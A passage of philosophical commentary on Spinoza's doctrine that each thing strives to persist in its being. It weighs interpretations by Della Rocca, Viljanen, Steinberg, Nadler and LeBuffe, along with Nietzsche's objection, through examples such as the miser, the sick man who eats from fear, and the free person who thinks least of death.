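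Della Rocca now thinks this explanation does not go far enough. Nothing in the proof of proposition 12 depends on foresight, and in the *Short Treatise* Spinoza ascribed the striving for a better state to each thing, not just to people. On his newer explanation, which is meant to cover everything, a thing's power of acting increases when it comes to depend less on outside things in producing some effect. The motion of a stone in a whirling sling depends largely on the sling. Once the sling drops away, the stone's motion depends on how it was already moving, so the stone is to that extent more active.

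Suppose a thing's power fails to increase, and nothing outside is holding it back. The reason would have to be in the thing's own essence. But if an essence could keep the thing's power from rising, Della Rocca argues, it could also make that power fall, since either way it would be keeping the power below a certain level. Nothing would then stop it from reducing the power to zero, which would destroy the thing. Spinoza has ruled out self-destruction, so no thing's essence can limit its power, and everything strives for more power.

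Della Rocca raises the objection that moving bodies should then speed up by themselves, which Spinoza never claims. He replies that faster motion need not mean greater power and that, on his reading, a simplest body could not change its motion and remain itself. He also asks why a thing should not tend to lose power indefinitely instead of gaining it. He answers that such a decline would have no principled stopping point short of zero.

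The argument still seems to fail because it assumes that if a thing's power does not increase, something must be preventing the increase. When the taps are off, the water in a bath stays at the same level without anything holding it down, and we have no reason to think that the bath will drain. Similarly, an essence might contain neither a cause of greater power nor a cause of less. Della Rocca also accepts that each thing tends towards infinite power, and so towards being God, and goes on to argue that modes, as such, do not really exist. But if a horse cannot survive becoming a man, it is hard to see how a poet could survive becoming God.

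Viljanen has a simpler explanation. He reads a thing's "being" as including whatever follows from its essence, so to persist in one's being is to produce those effects as fully as circumstances allow. A person whose power has fallen will therefore strive for more without needing any extra motive.

This can explain why people strive for more than the recovery of what they have lost. Someone in perfect health, with nothing in her way, would have nothing further to strive for, but no one is ever in that position, because we are always subject to outside causes far more powerful than we are (Part 4, proposition 3). There is always some effect that a person's nature would produce if other things did not hinder it. Viljanen also argues that Spinoza's ethics, which emphasizes becoming as active as possible, would otherwise have little basis. That is a good reason to think that Spinoza meant this,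 though it does not show that he was entitled to it.

Viljanen's account succeeds as an interpretation. If a thing's being already includes the exercise of its power, proposition 12 follows from proposition 6. But proposition 6 is then a much stronger claim, and its proof must support all of it. The modest conclusion that things last until something destroys them does not imply that they strive for greater power.

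### Nietzsche's objection

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that Spinoza had made survival too important. In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he warned physiologists against treating self-preservation as the basic drive of living things. He held that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that survival is only one of the most common indirect results. He called the drive to self-preservation a superfluous purpose that Spinoza had inconsistently let into nature. In section 349 of *The Gay Science*, added in 1887, he argued that wanting merely to preserve oneself is a sign of distress, and he thought it significant that Spinoza had consumption. In his view, living things seek more power and often risk or sacrifice survival to get it.

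Spinoza's illness might explain why he found the doctrine attractive, but it has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true. Nietzsche's main objection would be strong against the *Theological-Political Treatise*, where things strive only to persist in their state. It is much weaker against the *Ethics*, where Spinoza identifies a thing's striving with its power and its essence, and denies that lasting longer makes anything more perfect. If Viljanen is right, a thing strives by producing the effects that follow from its nature. On this reading, a singer's striving is at work in her singing, not in a separate wish to be alive tomorrow. This requires no purpose in nature, since the singing follows from her essence. So far, Spinoza and Nietzsche largely agree.

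Spinoza and Nietzsche disagree about whether a living thing's own power can destroy it. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die within weeks. Nietzsche could say that the fish spent their strength and that their death was incidental. Spinoza would have to attribute the death to something outside the salmon's essence, such as the current or the long journey without food. But the salmon's own body drives it upriver and then breaks down, so Spinoza's explanation is hard to accept unless one already believes that nothing can destroy itself.

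## The miser: whether people always want to preserve themselves

Some people hardly seem to strive to preserve themselves. In the scholium to Part 4, proposition 44, Spinoza describes people who fix on one object so firmly that they believe they have it before them when it is absent. If a man dreams day and night about his mistress, his neighbours laugh at him and call him mad. They do not say the same of a miser who thinks only of money or an ambitious man who thinks only of glory, because such people do harm and their neighbours hate them for it. Spinoza considers greed, ambition and lust kinds of madness, though people do not count them as diseases.

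The miser is a difficulty for the doctrine of striving because he may ruin his health to save money. In the appendix to Part 4, Spinoza remarks that people who have mastered the arts of gain feed their bodies poorly because they regard whatever they spend on the body as lost wealth. Such a man might sit in an unheated room all winter even though he has enough money for coal. If striving to persist is his essence, it is hard to see how he can want to keep the money more than he wants to heat the room.

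### Appetite, desire and the good

Spinoza calls striving in mind and body together "appetite", and he calls it "desire" when the person is conscious of it (Part 3, proposition 9, scholium). A sleeper who pulls up his blanket has an appetite for warmth, which becomes a desire if he wakes, notices the cold and reaches for a second blanket. Spinoza adds later that the appetite is the same whether or not the person is conscious of it.

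The same scholium contains one of Spinoza's best-known claims, that we judge a thing to be good because we desire it, rather than desiring it because we judge it to be good. On this view, the miser's craving for money produces his high opinion of it, whereas most people would say that he craves money because he overestimates its value. Spinoza writes that a miser thinks plenty of money the best thing and lack of it the worst, while an ambitious man desires nothing so much as glory (Part 3, proposition 39, scholium). If Spinoza is right, arguing the miser out of his opinion does not address the craving that caused it.

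A man who already wants to be healthy begins to want to walk when his doctor tells him that walking is good for his heart. This seems to be a counterexample, but the advice only gives his existing desire a new object. If he did not care about his health, the advice probably would not make him want to walk.

Spinoza's account of association also suggests what might cause the miser's craving. When two affects have occurred together, the return of one brings back the other (Part 3, proposition 14), so almost anything can become a cause of joy by accident (proposition 15). In the appendix to Part 4, Spinoza says that money has become a token for everything, and that most people can hardly imagine a pleasure without thinking of money as its cause. The miser once used money to buy dinners and coats, so he could have come to associate that joy with the coins and still feel it when he handles them,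 even after he has stopped buying dinners.

This explains how he came to want money, but not what he wants it for. He might think money will keep him safe, he might want the pleasure of having it, or he might want it for its own sake.

### Whether everyone seeks their own advantage

Psychological egoism is the view that people always pursue their own advantage. In *Spinoza's Motivational Pluralism*, Steinberg (2025) traces the egoist reading of Spinoza from C. D. Broad's *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930) through Bennett and Garrett to Steven Nadler, who in 2020 called Spinoza's egoism "unadulterated and exceptionless". Nadler argues that because every desire comes from striving, we desire only what seems, rightly or wrongly, to promote our own well-being.

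The most explicit text supporting this reading is the appendix to Part 1, where Spinoza says that people do everything for an end, namely their own advantage. Another is Part 3, proposition 9, which says that the mind strives to persist both when its ideas are clear and when they are confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an egoist can use this proposition to argue that a person who harms himself still wants to persist, but is confused about what will help. The miser would then be like Peter, who drank the wine without knowing it was poisoned. He hoards because he is afraid of going without, and fails to see that the cold is the greater danger. No doubt some misers are like this.

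The Encyclopedia calls this view orthodox egoism and rejects it, partly because of the scholium about the miser. Spinoza insists that the miser thinks of only one object. If he sought money as a means of survival, he would be thinking of two, money and survival. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because people often stop thinking about the goal that makes them want something. A woman running to catch a train to her brother's wedding may think only of the train. The appendix to Part 4 provides better evidence, because Spinoza says there that the people he blames seek money neither from poverty nor to meet their needs.

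The Encyclopedia also cites Part 4, proposition 20, where Spinoza allows that a person may neglect his own advantage. An egoist can correctly reply that, according to the scholium, this happens only when external causes overcome the person. But this reply does not help the egoist much, because a miser overcome by greed may well want something other than what he himself sees as his advantage.

The Encyclopedia instead prefers predominant egoism, the view that most people, most of the time, consciously want to preserve themselves, because they mostly act rationally and pursue other ends only insofar as they are confused. This fits the miser well. But the claim about most people is hard to reconcile with the scholium to Part 4, proposition 35, where Spinoza says that people rarely live by reason. If confusion leads people to other ends, and most people are confused, we should expect other ends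 to be common. It would be safer to say only that people seek to preserve themselves insofar as they are rational, and to leave open how often that is.

### Whether everyone seeks joy

Michael LeBuffe, whose work Steinberg discusses, finds egoism so implausible that he would attribute it to Spinoza only as a last resort. We can tell by introspection that we want many things other than survival for their own sake. LeBuffe also asks why Spinoza would tell people that they should strive to preserve themselves (Part 4, proposition 18, scholium) if nobody could fail to do so.

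On his reading, people consciously pursue joy and anything they associate with it. His main text is Part 3, proposition 28, where Spinoza says that we strive to bring about whatever we imagine will lead to joy. This need not be egoism again, because although joy is an increase in power, a person can want it without thinking of it as power. The miser would sit in the cold because he expects to enjoy counting his coins.

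Steinberg has several objections. One is that Spinoza proves proposition 28 from proposition 12, which concerns things that increase the body's power. If Spinoza were describing exactly what people have in mind, he could not simply replace "power" with "joy". Another is that introspection also counts against LeBuffe, since people often act without thinking of their own pleasure. A mother who snatches her child from a fire is not looking forward to her relief.

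A further objection is that the joy the miser will feel tonight does not exist yet, so it cannot cause him to act this morning. Della Rocca has suggested that imagining a future joy produces a joy now, citing Part 3, proposition 18, where Spinoza says that the image of a future thing affects us in the same way as the image of a present one. Steinberg replies that the proposition is about things, not our feelings towards them. If you would be happy to see your cat now, the thought that you will see it this evening makes you happy now, even if you don't think about how happy you will be.

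Steinberg therefore takes joy to be part of how we imagine a thing, not part of what we want. The miser imagines coins joyfully and wants the coins themselves. This reading is simpler than LeBuffe's and closer to ordinary experience, but the wording of proposition 28 fits LeBuffe's better, since "will lead to joy" most naturally describes a thing's results.

### Wanting money for its own sake

If joy is only the way in which people want things, then people with different joys can want different things, with no common goal behind them. Steinberg holds this view and calls it motivational pluralism. It depends on distinguishing desire from striving. At the end of Part 3, Spinoza defines desire as a person's essence, or striving, insofar as some change or condition in the person determines it to do something in particular. The miser's striving lasts as long as he does, but his desires vary with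 his joys and sadnesses. So even if his striving aims at persistence, it doesn't follow that each of his desires does.

Spinoza recognizes as many kinds of desire as there are kinds of objects that affect us (Part 3, proposition 56), and he says a drunkard's gladness is very different from a philosopher's (proposition 57, scholium). Steinberg concedes that this variety does not settle whether people always want to preserve themselves, since all these desires might still serve that single goal. A man may want a hammer, nails and a ladder only because he wants to mend his roof.

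Steinberg's strongest evidence comes from the opening of the *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*, an early unfinished work on method. Spinoza says there that most people pursue wealth, honour or sensual pleasure, and that wealth distracts the mind especially when people seek it "only for its own sake" because they assume it is the highest good. He advises them to treat all three as means to something else. The advice would make no sense if people could only treat them as means. Since greed, ambition and lust appear together again in the scholium about the miser, Steinberg sees no reason to think Spinoza had changed his mind.

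Money has thus become a final goal for the miser rather than an instrumental one. This is compatible with Part 4, proposition 25, which an egoist might cite as an objection. The proposition states that nobody strives to preserve his being for the sake of anything else. It implies that self-preservation is never merely a means, but not that everything else is a means to self-preservation.

The miser is a counterexample to only one of the two kinds of egoism that Steinberg distinguishes. He is a counterexample to the claim that we want only our own welfare for its own sake. But he fits the claim that we may want many things for their own sake, but always for ourselves, since he wants the money to be his. Steinberg rejects this second claim using other cases, such as the rational desire to help other people.

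### Where a desire comes from and what it is for

Egoists have a way to accommodate such cases. Steinberg quotes Garrett's suggestion that Spinoza can accept that altruism exists, provided that it is always caused by the individual's striving for self-preservation. Nadler cites this in defence of egoism. Steinberg objects that this defence commits a version of the genetic fallacy, inferring what a thing is like from how it arose. Beethoven composed in an untidy flat, but his symphonies are not untidy. Similarly, a desire may arise from a striving to persist without being a desire to persist.

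The egoist can answer that striving does more than give rise to desires. For Spinoza, striving is a person's essence, and everything the person does partly expresses it, whereas the flat where a symphony was written is no part of the symphony. Steinberg mentions a proposal that would strengthen this answer. Karolina Hübner and Róbert Mátyási, two other interpreters of Spinoza, argue that a thing inherits the properties of whatever it expresses. If desires express striving, they may therefore be directed towards persistence too.

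However, desires cannot inherit all the properties of striving, because striving involves no fixed span of time, while hunger ends once we eat. So the egoist still has to show that desires inherit its direction toward persistence, which does not follow from the general principle.

Steinberg himself accepts much of the egoist's answer. He calls Spinoza a constitutive egoist, meaning that every desire is a particular way of striving to persist, whatever the person has in mind. He compares this with a thirsty man reaching for a glass of water. The man is reaching for H₂O, even if he has never heard of it, but we explain his movement by his thought of something to drink. In the same way, the miser's underlying aim is to persist, but we explain what he does by his thought of money.

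That makes the remaining disagreement fairly small. Steinberg's charge against Nadler is fair if egoism is a claim about what people consciously want. But if egoism means only that every desire involves a striving to persist, Steinberg is an egoist too. However, this second claim seems compatible with anything a person might do, and it is odd to describe a man who freezes beside his money as preserving himself.

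Spinoza would reply that the greed is not entirely the miser's own. The strength of a passion depends on the power of an external cause compared with ours (Part 4, proposition 5), and a passion can overcome everything else a person does (proposition 6). The striving is the miser's, but his experiences with money have directed it at the wrong object. This reply is consistent and resembles Spinoza's treatment of the candle. It also means that observing misers could hardly ever count against the doctrine, because Spinoza can attribute whatever harms them to something outside their nature.

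The distinction between the underlying aim and the conscious goal does help with another problem. Spinoza says that we call things good because we desire them, but he also defines good as what we certainly know to be useful to us (Part 4, definition 1). The miser desires his hoard and so calls it good, although it does him no good. On Steinberg's account, what is good for the miser depends on his underlying striving, not on what he consciously wants. He can therefore be wrong about what is good for him, even though nothing would be good or bad for him if he were not striving for anything.

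### When the miser knows better

Suppose a friend makes the miser understand that the cold is damaging his lungs and that coal would do him more good than coins. He may still keep his coins instead of buying coal.

The miser's greed will yield only to a contrary and stronger affect. Spinoza's proof of this (Part 4, proposition 7) relies on the connection between mind and body. Every affect in the mind corresponds to a condition of the body, and only a contrary and stronger bodily condition can end that condition. The stronger condition corresponds in turn to a contrary and stronger affect in the mind.

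Fear illustrates this (proposition 1, scholium). Suppose a woman is afraid that her son's ship has sunk. If she hears that it is safe in harbour, her fear disappears, and it disappears just as completely if the report is a lie. In each case, the new image drives out the old one because it is stronger, whether or not it is true.

Knowledge of good and evil still has some power, because Spinoza identifies it with joy or sadness that we are conscious of (proposition 8). The miser who has learned how the cold is harming him feels some sadness at it and some desire for a fire. This knowledge can restrain his greed, but only insofar as it is itself an affect (proposition 14).

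The desire that comes from true knowledge often loses to a passion. Its strength depends on human power alone, because it follows from our understanding. A passion also draws on outside causes, whose power surpasses ours without limit, so it can be stronger (proposition 15). We also feel more strongly about what we imagine as present than about what we imagine as future (proposition 9, corollary), so a present pleasure more easily overcomes a desire for a future good (proposition 16). The desire is weaker still when the good is contingent, which means roughly that nothing in its nature guarantees or rules out its existence (proposition 17). The miser can see his coins this evening, but the healthy spring he would gain by spending them is months away, and he cannot be sure it will come.

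Spinoza does not think it rational to prefer the present in this way. If we knew adequately how long things last, a future good would move us as much as a present one, and we would give up a smaller good now for a greater one later (proposition 62, scholium). But our knowledge of how long things last is very poor. Our true knowledge of good and evil is general, and we have to imagine when particular things will happen, which makes distant ones seem faint. The miser may know that cold harms the lungs without vividly imagining himself coughing in March.

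In the scholium to proposition 17, Spinoza quotes a line Ovid gave Medea: "The better path I gaze at and approve, The worse—I follow." He also quotes Ecclesiastes on how increasing knowledge increases sorrow. He then warns readers not to conclude that ignorance is better than knowledge, or that a wise man has no more control over his affects than a fool. He wants to find out what reason can't do before Part 5, where he turns to what it can do.

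This qualifies Socrates' argument in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who knows the better course takes the worse. Spinoza accepts something close to that view, since he holds that everyone necessarily desires what he judges to be good (Part 4, proposition 19). But a person can desire something without desiring it most. The miser who knows better does want the coal, but he wants the money more.

Spinoza may not be able to describe this man consistently. If judging something good is just being conscious of an affect, the miser's strongest affect should produce his firmest judgement, and he should think that money is best. Most misers probably do. To explain the one who knows better, Spinoza has to separate what an idea represents from how strongly it moves us, much as he separates the sun's known distance from its apparent one. The miser's idea that coal is better for him could similarly be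 true and clear but have little force. This answer seems sound, but it makes proposition 8 harder to accept as stated, because judging one thing better than another appears to be more than feeling joy or sadness.

Spinoza argues that, other things being equal, a desire that arises from joy is stronger than one that arises from sadness, because the outside cause of the joy adds its power to the person's own (proposition 18). The friend may therefore do better to stop warning the miser about his lungs. An evening beside someone else's fire might persuade the miser to spend his money sooner than another warning would.

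## The sick man and the healthy man: when self-preservation is virtue

If a warning about his lungs moves the miser, it does so by frightening him. Spinoza distrusts fear even when it makes people do what is good for them. In the scholium to the corollary of Part 4, proposition 63, he describes a sick man who eats food he dislikes because he fears death. A healthy man enjoys his food, and so enjoys life more than if he feared death and directly wanted to avoid it.

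Both men keep themselves alive by eating, but Spinoza does not call them both virtuous, even though he bases virtue on self-preservation. He argues in proposition 63 that anyone who does good out of fear, to escape an evil, is not led by reason. The sick man's meal takes him more effort, but that does not make him more virtuous.

### Eating from fear

Every affect that arises from reason is a form of joy or desire. Fear is a form of sadness, so it cannot arise from reason. A desire that arises from reason comes from joy and aims at something good, and it avoids evil only indirectly (proposition 63, corollary). The healthy man, for example, eats because he enjoys his food, and so avoids starvation without needing to think about it.

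The sick man's disgust and fear are both passive. Spinoza says that nobody refuses food by the necessity of his own nature (proposition 20, scholium), so the disgust must have an outside cause, presumably the illness. The fear also depends on outside causes, and the man eats only because his fear is stronger than his disgust.

In the scholium about the sick man, Spinoza also mentions a judge who condemns a criminal to death from love of the public welfare, without hatred or anger, and so acts from reason alone. Another judge might pass the same sentence in a rage. In proposition 59, Spinoza argues that reason could lead us to do anything a passion leads us to do. His example is a man who raises his arm, clenches his fist and brings it down hard. Considered only as a movement, the blow shows what a human body can do, and either anger or a clear idea could accompany it.

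So illness itself doesn't keep the sick man from acting virtuously. Another patient might swallow the same bitter broth because she understands it will give her the strength to go back to her garden. Reason allows her to choose a lesser evil now for the greater good it will cause later (proposition 66, corollary). Her desire to be well explains why she eats, without any reference to fear.

The healthy man is not a perfect example of virtue either. His pleasure comes partly from the food, an outside cause, and dogs enjoy food too. Spinoza's proof of proposition 59 may answer this objection. It holds that joy agrees with reason insofar as it is good, and that the mind is passive in such joy only because the person's power has not yet grown enough for him to conceive himself and his actions adequately. The healthy man could therefore come to understand what he is doing and still enjoy it, whereas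 the sick man, if he understood, would no longer eat out of fear. This seems a good reason for the contrast, but it implies that a healthy man who eats without thinking acts from virtue only in part, if at all.

Spinoza thinks that because people seldom live by reason, hope and fear do more good than harm, and people who feel them are easier to lead towards reason (proposition 54, scholium). The frightened patient at least survives, and his appetite may return. But Spinoza objects to moralists who rely on fear. He writes that they are better at condemning vice than at teaching virtue, and that they only make other people as wretched as themselves (proposition 63, scholium).

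### Virtue as power

Spinoza's word for virtue is the Latin *virtus*, which can also mean strength or excellence. English keeps some of this sense in phrases like "the healing virtues of a herb". In definition 8 of Part 4, Spinoza defines a person's virtue as his essence insofar as it has the power to bring about things that we can understand through the laws of his nature alone. We cannot understand the sick man's meal in this way, because to explain it we have to mention his illness and whatever made him afraid.

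In the scholium to proposition 18, Spinoza sketches what he calls the dictates of reason before he begins the formal proofs. He hopes to win over readers who think that seeking one's own advantage leads to impiety. He argues that because reason demands nothing contrary to nature, it demands that everyone love himself, seek what is really useful to him, and strive to preserve his being as far as he can.

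The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs this as an argument with two premises:

(1) What reason demands is never contrary to nature.

(2) A person who failed to pursue his own advantage would be acting contrary to nature.

Spinoza's first premise is that reason demands nothing contrary to nature, and he concludes that reason demands that everyone seek his own advantage. The Encyclopedia takes "contrary to nature" to mean impossible, which makes the premise a version of the principle that we can only be obliged to do what we can do.

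On this reading, it does not follow that reason demands that people seek their own advantage. If they cannot help seeking it, reason cannot demand that they neglect it, but it might make no demand either way. Similarly, no rule tells people to stay on the ground, since they cannot float off it.

Spinoza uses definition 8 to reach a similar conclusion without relying on what reason demands. In proposition 20, he claims that the more a person strives to preserve his being, and is able to do so, the more virtue he has. This is because virtue is a person's power, his essence defines that power, and his essence is his striving. Trying hard is not enough without the ability to succeed. A man who takes mercury every morning to stay healthy is trying hard to preserve himself, but he does it badly because mercury is poisonous.

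Nobody can want to live well, Spinoza continues, without wanting to live (proposition 21). He considers this self-evident, but it shows only that living is a condition of living well. A woman who wants to sing well must want to sing, though she might have no interest in singing badly. In proposition 22, he makes the stronger claim that we can conceive no virtue as prior to the striving to preserve oneself. That striving is a person's essence, so a virtue prior to it would require the essence to be prior to itself. He infers in the corollary that this striving is the first and only foundation of virtue. If someone said that courage was more basic, and that we should preserve ourselves only to be courageous, Spinoza would reply that courage is a person's power, and that nobody has powers prior to his essence.

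Proposition 23 excludes the sick man, who might otherwise still qualify. Someone who acts because he has inadequate ideas is passive, so his essence alone does not explain what he does. By Definition 8, such an action does not follow from his virtue. A person acts from virtue only insofar as he acts because he understands.

Proposition 24 then connects self-preservation with understanding. To act entirely from virtue is to act, live and preserve one's being under the guidance of reason, on the basis of seeking one's own advantage. Spinoza adds that acting, living and preserving one's being "are identical in meaning", and he later relies heavily on this equation.

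Rutherford, in *Summary of Spinoza's Ethical Theory*, explains that understanding adds a guarantee. A person's desires are fully his own, and guaranteed to tend to preserve him, only when he is their adequate cause. Other desires, such as a craving for fatty food, may help or harm him. The sick man's fear happened to make him eat, but it might have made him drink poison if a quack had offered it. The guarantee covers only what follows from the person's own nature, so lightning can still kill someone whose ideas are all adequate.

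### Why self-preservation is never a means

In proposition 25, Spinoza claims that no one strives to preserve his being for the sake of anything else. Many people would say they do. A widower who no longer cares about his own life might take his medicine because his young daughter needs him.

The proposition is about striving, which Steinberg distinguishes from desire. (Elwes's translation has "wishes", but the Latin verb is the one Spinoza uses for striving.) The widower consciously desires to live for his daughter, which would refute Spinoza if the proposition described what people have in mind. But Spinoza can accept that the widower has this desire and still deny that his daughter is the reason he strives at all.

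Spinoza first argues that a thing's own essence defines its striving, and that its striving to preserve itself follows from this essence alone. The daughter helps explain why the widower's striving takes the form of a wish to recover, but he would be striving even if she had never been born. Spinoza then argues that if a man did strive to preserve himself for the sake of something else, that thing would be the foundation of virtue, which contradicts the corollary of proposition 22.

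The first argument shows that a person does not get his striving from his daughter, his king or any other particular thing. Spinoza also needs it to show that a person never preserves himself for the sake of some other activity of his own, and it doesn't. Suppose that playing the violin were part of a woman's essence. Her essence alone would then explain why she kept herself alive, but she might be doing it in order to play.

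Spinoza could answer that anything that really follows from her essence belongs to her being. She would then be preserving her being when she played, so playing would not be a further goal that her survival served. Proposition 25 alone is only a claim about where striving comes from, but the equation in proposition 24 suggests this answer. Because it equates self-preservation with acting from one's nature, the first can't be a means to the second.

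Self-preservation is therefore never an instrumental goal for Spinoza. It is not quite an ordinary final goal either, since the widower may not want survival for its own sake. He still strives to persist as long as he exists, because that striving is his essence.

In the scholium to proposition 18, Spinoza writes that we should desire virtue, too, for its own sake, since nothing is more excellent or more useful to us. Steinberg contrasts this with a passage in Part 5 about people who regard strength of character as a burden, which they hope to put down after death and be rewarded for having carried. Like the sick man eating unpleasant food, they practice virtue because of what they fear or hope will follow.

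### From staying alive to understanding

For Spinoza, virtue is preserving oneself under the guidance of reason, and in proposition 26 he argues that reason strives only to understand. A thing's striving is its essence, which has the force to continue existing and to do whatever necessarily follows from its nature. The essence of reason is our mind insofar as it understands clearly and distinctly, so what follows from it is understanding. When the mind reasons, its striving to preserve its being is therefore a striving to understand.

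The effort to understand is the foundation of virtue (proposition 22, corollary), and we do not strive to understand for the sake of any further end (proposition 25). A surveyor may learn geometry to earn his living, but insofar as he is rational, he would want to understand the proofs even if nobody paid him to measure fields.

Spinoza then claims that we can know with certainty that something is good only if it really leads to understanding, and evil only if it can prevent understanding (proposition 27). We can be certain only when we have adequate ideas, and insofar as we have them, we judge only understanding and whatever leads to it to be useful.

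Spinoza still leaves room for the healthy man's dinner. In the scholium to proposition 45, he writes that a wise man refreshes himself with moderate and pleasant food and drink, as well as with scents, plants, clothes, music, sports and the theatre. He does so because the human body has many parts with different natures, which constantly need fresh and varied nourishment. Without it, the body could not do everything it is capable of, and the mind would be less able to understand many things at once. The stew is good because it helps the man to think, and an evening at a comedy may be good for the same reason.

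Finally, Spinoza argues that the mind's highest good is knowledge of God and its highest virtue is to know God (proposition 28). The mind can understand nothing greater, because God is absolutely infinite and nothing can exist or be conceived without him. This knowledge does not require prayer or revelation, since God is Nature. In section 4 of the appendix to Part 4, Spinoza says that perfecting the intellect means understanding God, his attributes and the actions that follow from his nature. An anatomist who discovers how the heart moves the blood has learned something about God in this sense.

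One could object that understanding a greater thing is not always a greater achievement. A beekeeper may know all about bees and have only a vague idea of the universe. Spinoza would reply that nobody can fully understand bees except as part of Nature, so the beekeeper already has some knowledge of God. This makes proposition 28 easier to accept but less informative, because knowledge of God is then not a separate subject that someone could study instead of bees.

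### Whether the meaning changes

A critic may suspect that "preserving one's being" changes its meaning as Spinoza moves, within a few pages, from eating to the knowledge of God. In the scholium to proposition 20, it includes eating enough and not killing oneself, but by proposition 26 it means understanding. If these are different, an argument that we necessarily strive for the first gives us no reason to think we strive for the second.

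The problem resembles the gap between stones and people that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in the doctrine of striving. Proposition 25 of Part 4 makes the problem more serious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many passages seem to make staying alive the best thing for each of us, but explains that the real good is the knowledge of God, which our lives "are best spent in obtaining".

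Spinoza has to show that a mind preserves its being by understanding. He can't just say that we stay alive in order to understand, because taken literally that makes life a means to knowledge, and by proposition 25 preserving one's being is never a means to anything else.

His defenders can reply that a mind's being consists in its power to think. Viljanen observes that Spinoza equates active understanding and virtue with unhindered striving. On Spinoza's account, a mind is made of ideas, and nothing is left of it without its thinking, much as nothing is left of a dance once the dancers stop moving. So when a mind persists in its being, it is producing ideas. Inadequate ideas come partly from outside causes, but the ideas a mind produces by itself are adequate, and having adequate ideas is understanding.

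On this reply, "preserving one's being" keeps its meaning but involves different activities in different things, just as staying in practice involves running for a sprinter and playing scales for a pianist. The preface to Part 4 supports this reply, since Spinoza there identifies a thing's perfection with its essence insofar as it exists and produces effects, regardless of how long it lasts.

Still, I grant the critic that a mind strives to persist with its confused ideas as well as its clear ones (Part 3, proposition 9).

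A daydreamer's mind is therefore also preserving its being. Spinoza excludes daydreams from virtue because they depend on outside causes, and he gets that restriction from definition 8, not from the doctrine of striving. So striving is not quite the only foundation of virtue, since virtue also depends on that definition.

The body is harder to fit into this account, because a person is a body as well as a mind, and a body persists when its parts keep their ratio of motion and rest. Rutherford finds it unclear how neatly the propositions about the body (38 and 39) fit with the main argument. Spinoza would answer that mind and body are one thing, so a body capable of many things goes with a mind capable of understanding many things. But a strong ploughman may live to ninety without understanding much, and Spinoza wrote the *Ethics* with diseased lungs.

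Sometimes a person has to choose between safety and understanding. Suppose a geologist could learn a great deal from an active volcano, but working near it would probably shorten her life. Lin takes the striving in Part 3, proposition 6 to be an effort to stay in existence. On that reading, the geologist should keep away unless what she learns will make her safer. If instead her being is her power to think, she may have good reason to go, since a thing does not become more perfect by lasting longer. But her death would also end her study of volcanoes.

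Spinoza does not say how to weigh these considerations. He gives a reason for identifying a mind's self-preservation with understanding, so the critic is wrong that he simply swaps one meaning for another. But that reason does not show that what is best for the mind is always what keeps the whole person alive. The two usually coincide, since hungry and frightened people think badly, and the example of the healthy man makes it easy to forget that they can differ.

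### Advice for people who already strive

A further question, which Steinberg cites from a 2004 article by LeBuffe, is why people would need advice to do what they cannot help doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem. According to Rutherford, the dictates of reason are adequate ideas that cause us to act in our real interest when we have them. Following a dictate would then just mean that an idea has had its usual effect, and it is hard to see how such an idea could count as guidance on what anyone ought to do.

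Proposition 20 provides part of an answer, because people differ in how well they can preserve themselves. A man lost in a forest already wants to get out, but a map could help him. Similarly, Spinoza specifies in the scholium to proposition 18 that people should seek what is *really* useful to them. The miser strives as much as anyone, but this advice could help him see that he should buy coal.

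Rutherford says that Spinoza gives people the means to live ethically, an understanding of their place in nature, more than he urges them to do so. This fits Spinoza's denial of free will. If every desire has a cause, advice can change what people do only by being one of those causes, and a proof that someone understands may be a very effective one.

Such advice cannot support blame in the usual sense. Spinoza accepts this, since in the preface to Part 4 he denies that nature ever fails or makes mistakes. Causes led the sick man to eat from fear, and we can say only that there is a better way to eat.

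To say that it is better, we need a standard. Spinoza explains that people first called a house perfect when it was finished as the builder intended. They later formed general ideas of houses and judged particular houses by them, and then mistakenly judged natural things the same way, as if nature had plans too. He still keeps the words "good" and "bad", because we want to form an idea of a human being as a model to look to. By "good" he means what we certainly know to be a means of coming closer to this model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this lets him distinguish what a person wants from what is worth wanting.

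The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Spinoza can avoid an arbitrary choice of model by taking the model to be a person with the greatest possible power of acting. Without such a standard, a duellist could admire a man who kills without hesitation, and a monk could admire one who never leaves his cell. Nadler goes further. In a review of Nadler's *Think Least of Death*, Grey explains that for Nadler human nature is the same in everyone, so the model is objective and every human being necessarily strives towards it.

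Nadler's view would explain why the advice applies to everyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the preface, where Spinoza says that good and bad are only ways of thinking that we form by comparing things. The Encyclopedia's suggestion is safer. How much power someone has is not a matter of taste, even if we are the ones who choose to compare people by their power.

### The free person and death

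The model is probably the free person, whom Spinoza introduces in the scholium to proposition 66. A person led by affects or opinions is a slave, because he acts without knowing what he is doing. A free person is his own master and does only what he knows to be most important in life.

In proposition 67, Spinoza claims that a free person thinks of nothing less than of death, and that his wisdom is "a meditation not of death but of life". This is consistent with basing virtue on self-preservation. The proof relies on the contrast between the sick man and the healthy man. A free person is not led by fear and desires the good directly. By proposition 24, this means that he desires to act, to live and to preserve his being. He still cares whether he survives, but he pays little attention to death because he is busy living, and thinking about survival more would not make him any better at it.

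*Spinozan Meditations on Life and Death* offers the stronger explanation that free people cannot meditate on death because their minds are otherwise occupied. It cites Part 5, proposition 38, where Spinoza says that the more the mind understands, the less it fears death. This is partly plausible, since people absorbed in a book can forget to eat. But "cannot" seems too strong. Spinoza also says that a free person shows as much virtue in avoiding dangers as in overcoming them (Part 4, proposition 69), and nobody can decide to avoid a danger without thinking about it.

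On Nadler's reading, as Grey describes it, a free person may feel afraid of death, but the fear will not determine what he does. This makes the model attainable. A model who felt no fear would not be, because Spinoza holds that human beings are always subject to passions (proposition 4, corollary). Even on this reading, nobody could be certain of staying free, because a passion can become strong enough to overcome everything else in a person (proposition 6).

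Spinoza finds the same contrast in the story of Adam (proposition 68, scholium). God forbade Adam, who was free, to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. Spinoza says that as soon as Adam ate from it, he would fear death more than he desired to live. Eating from the tree thus changed Adam from someone like the healthy man into someone like the sick man.

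## Two people who want the same thing: why self-preservation calls for helping others

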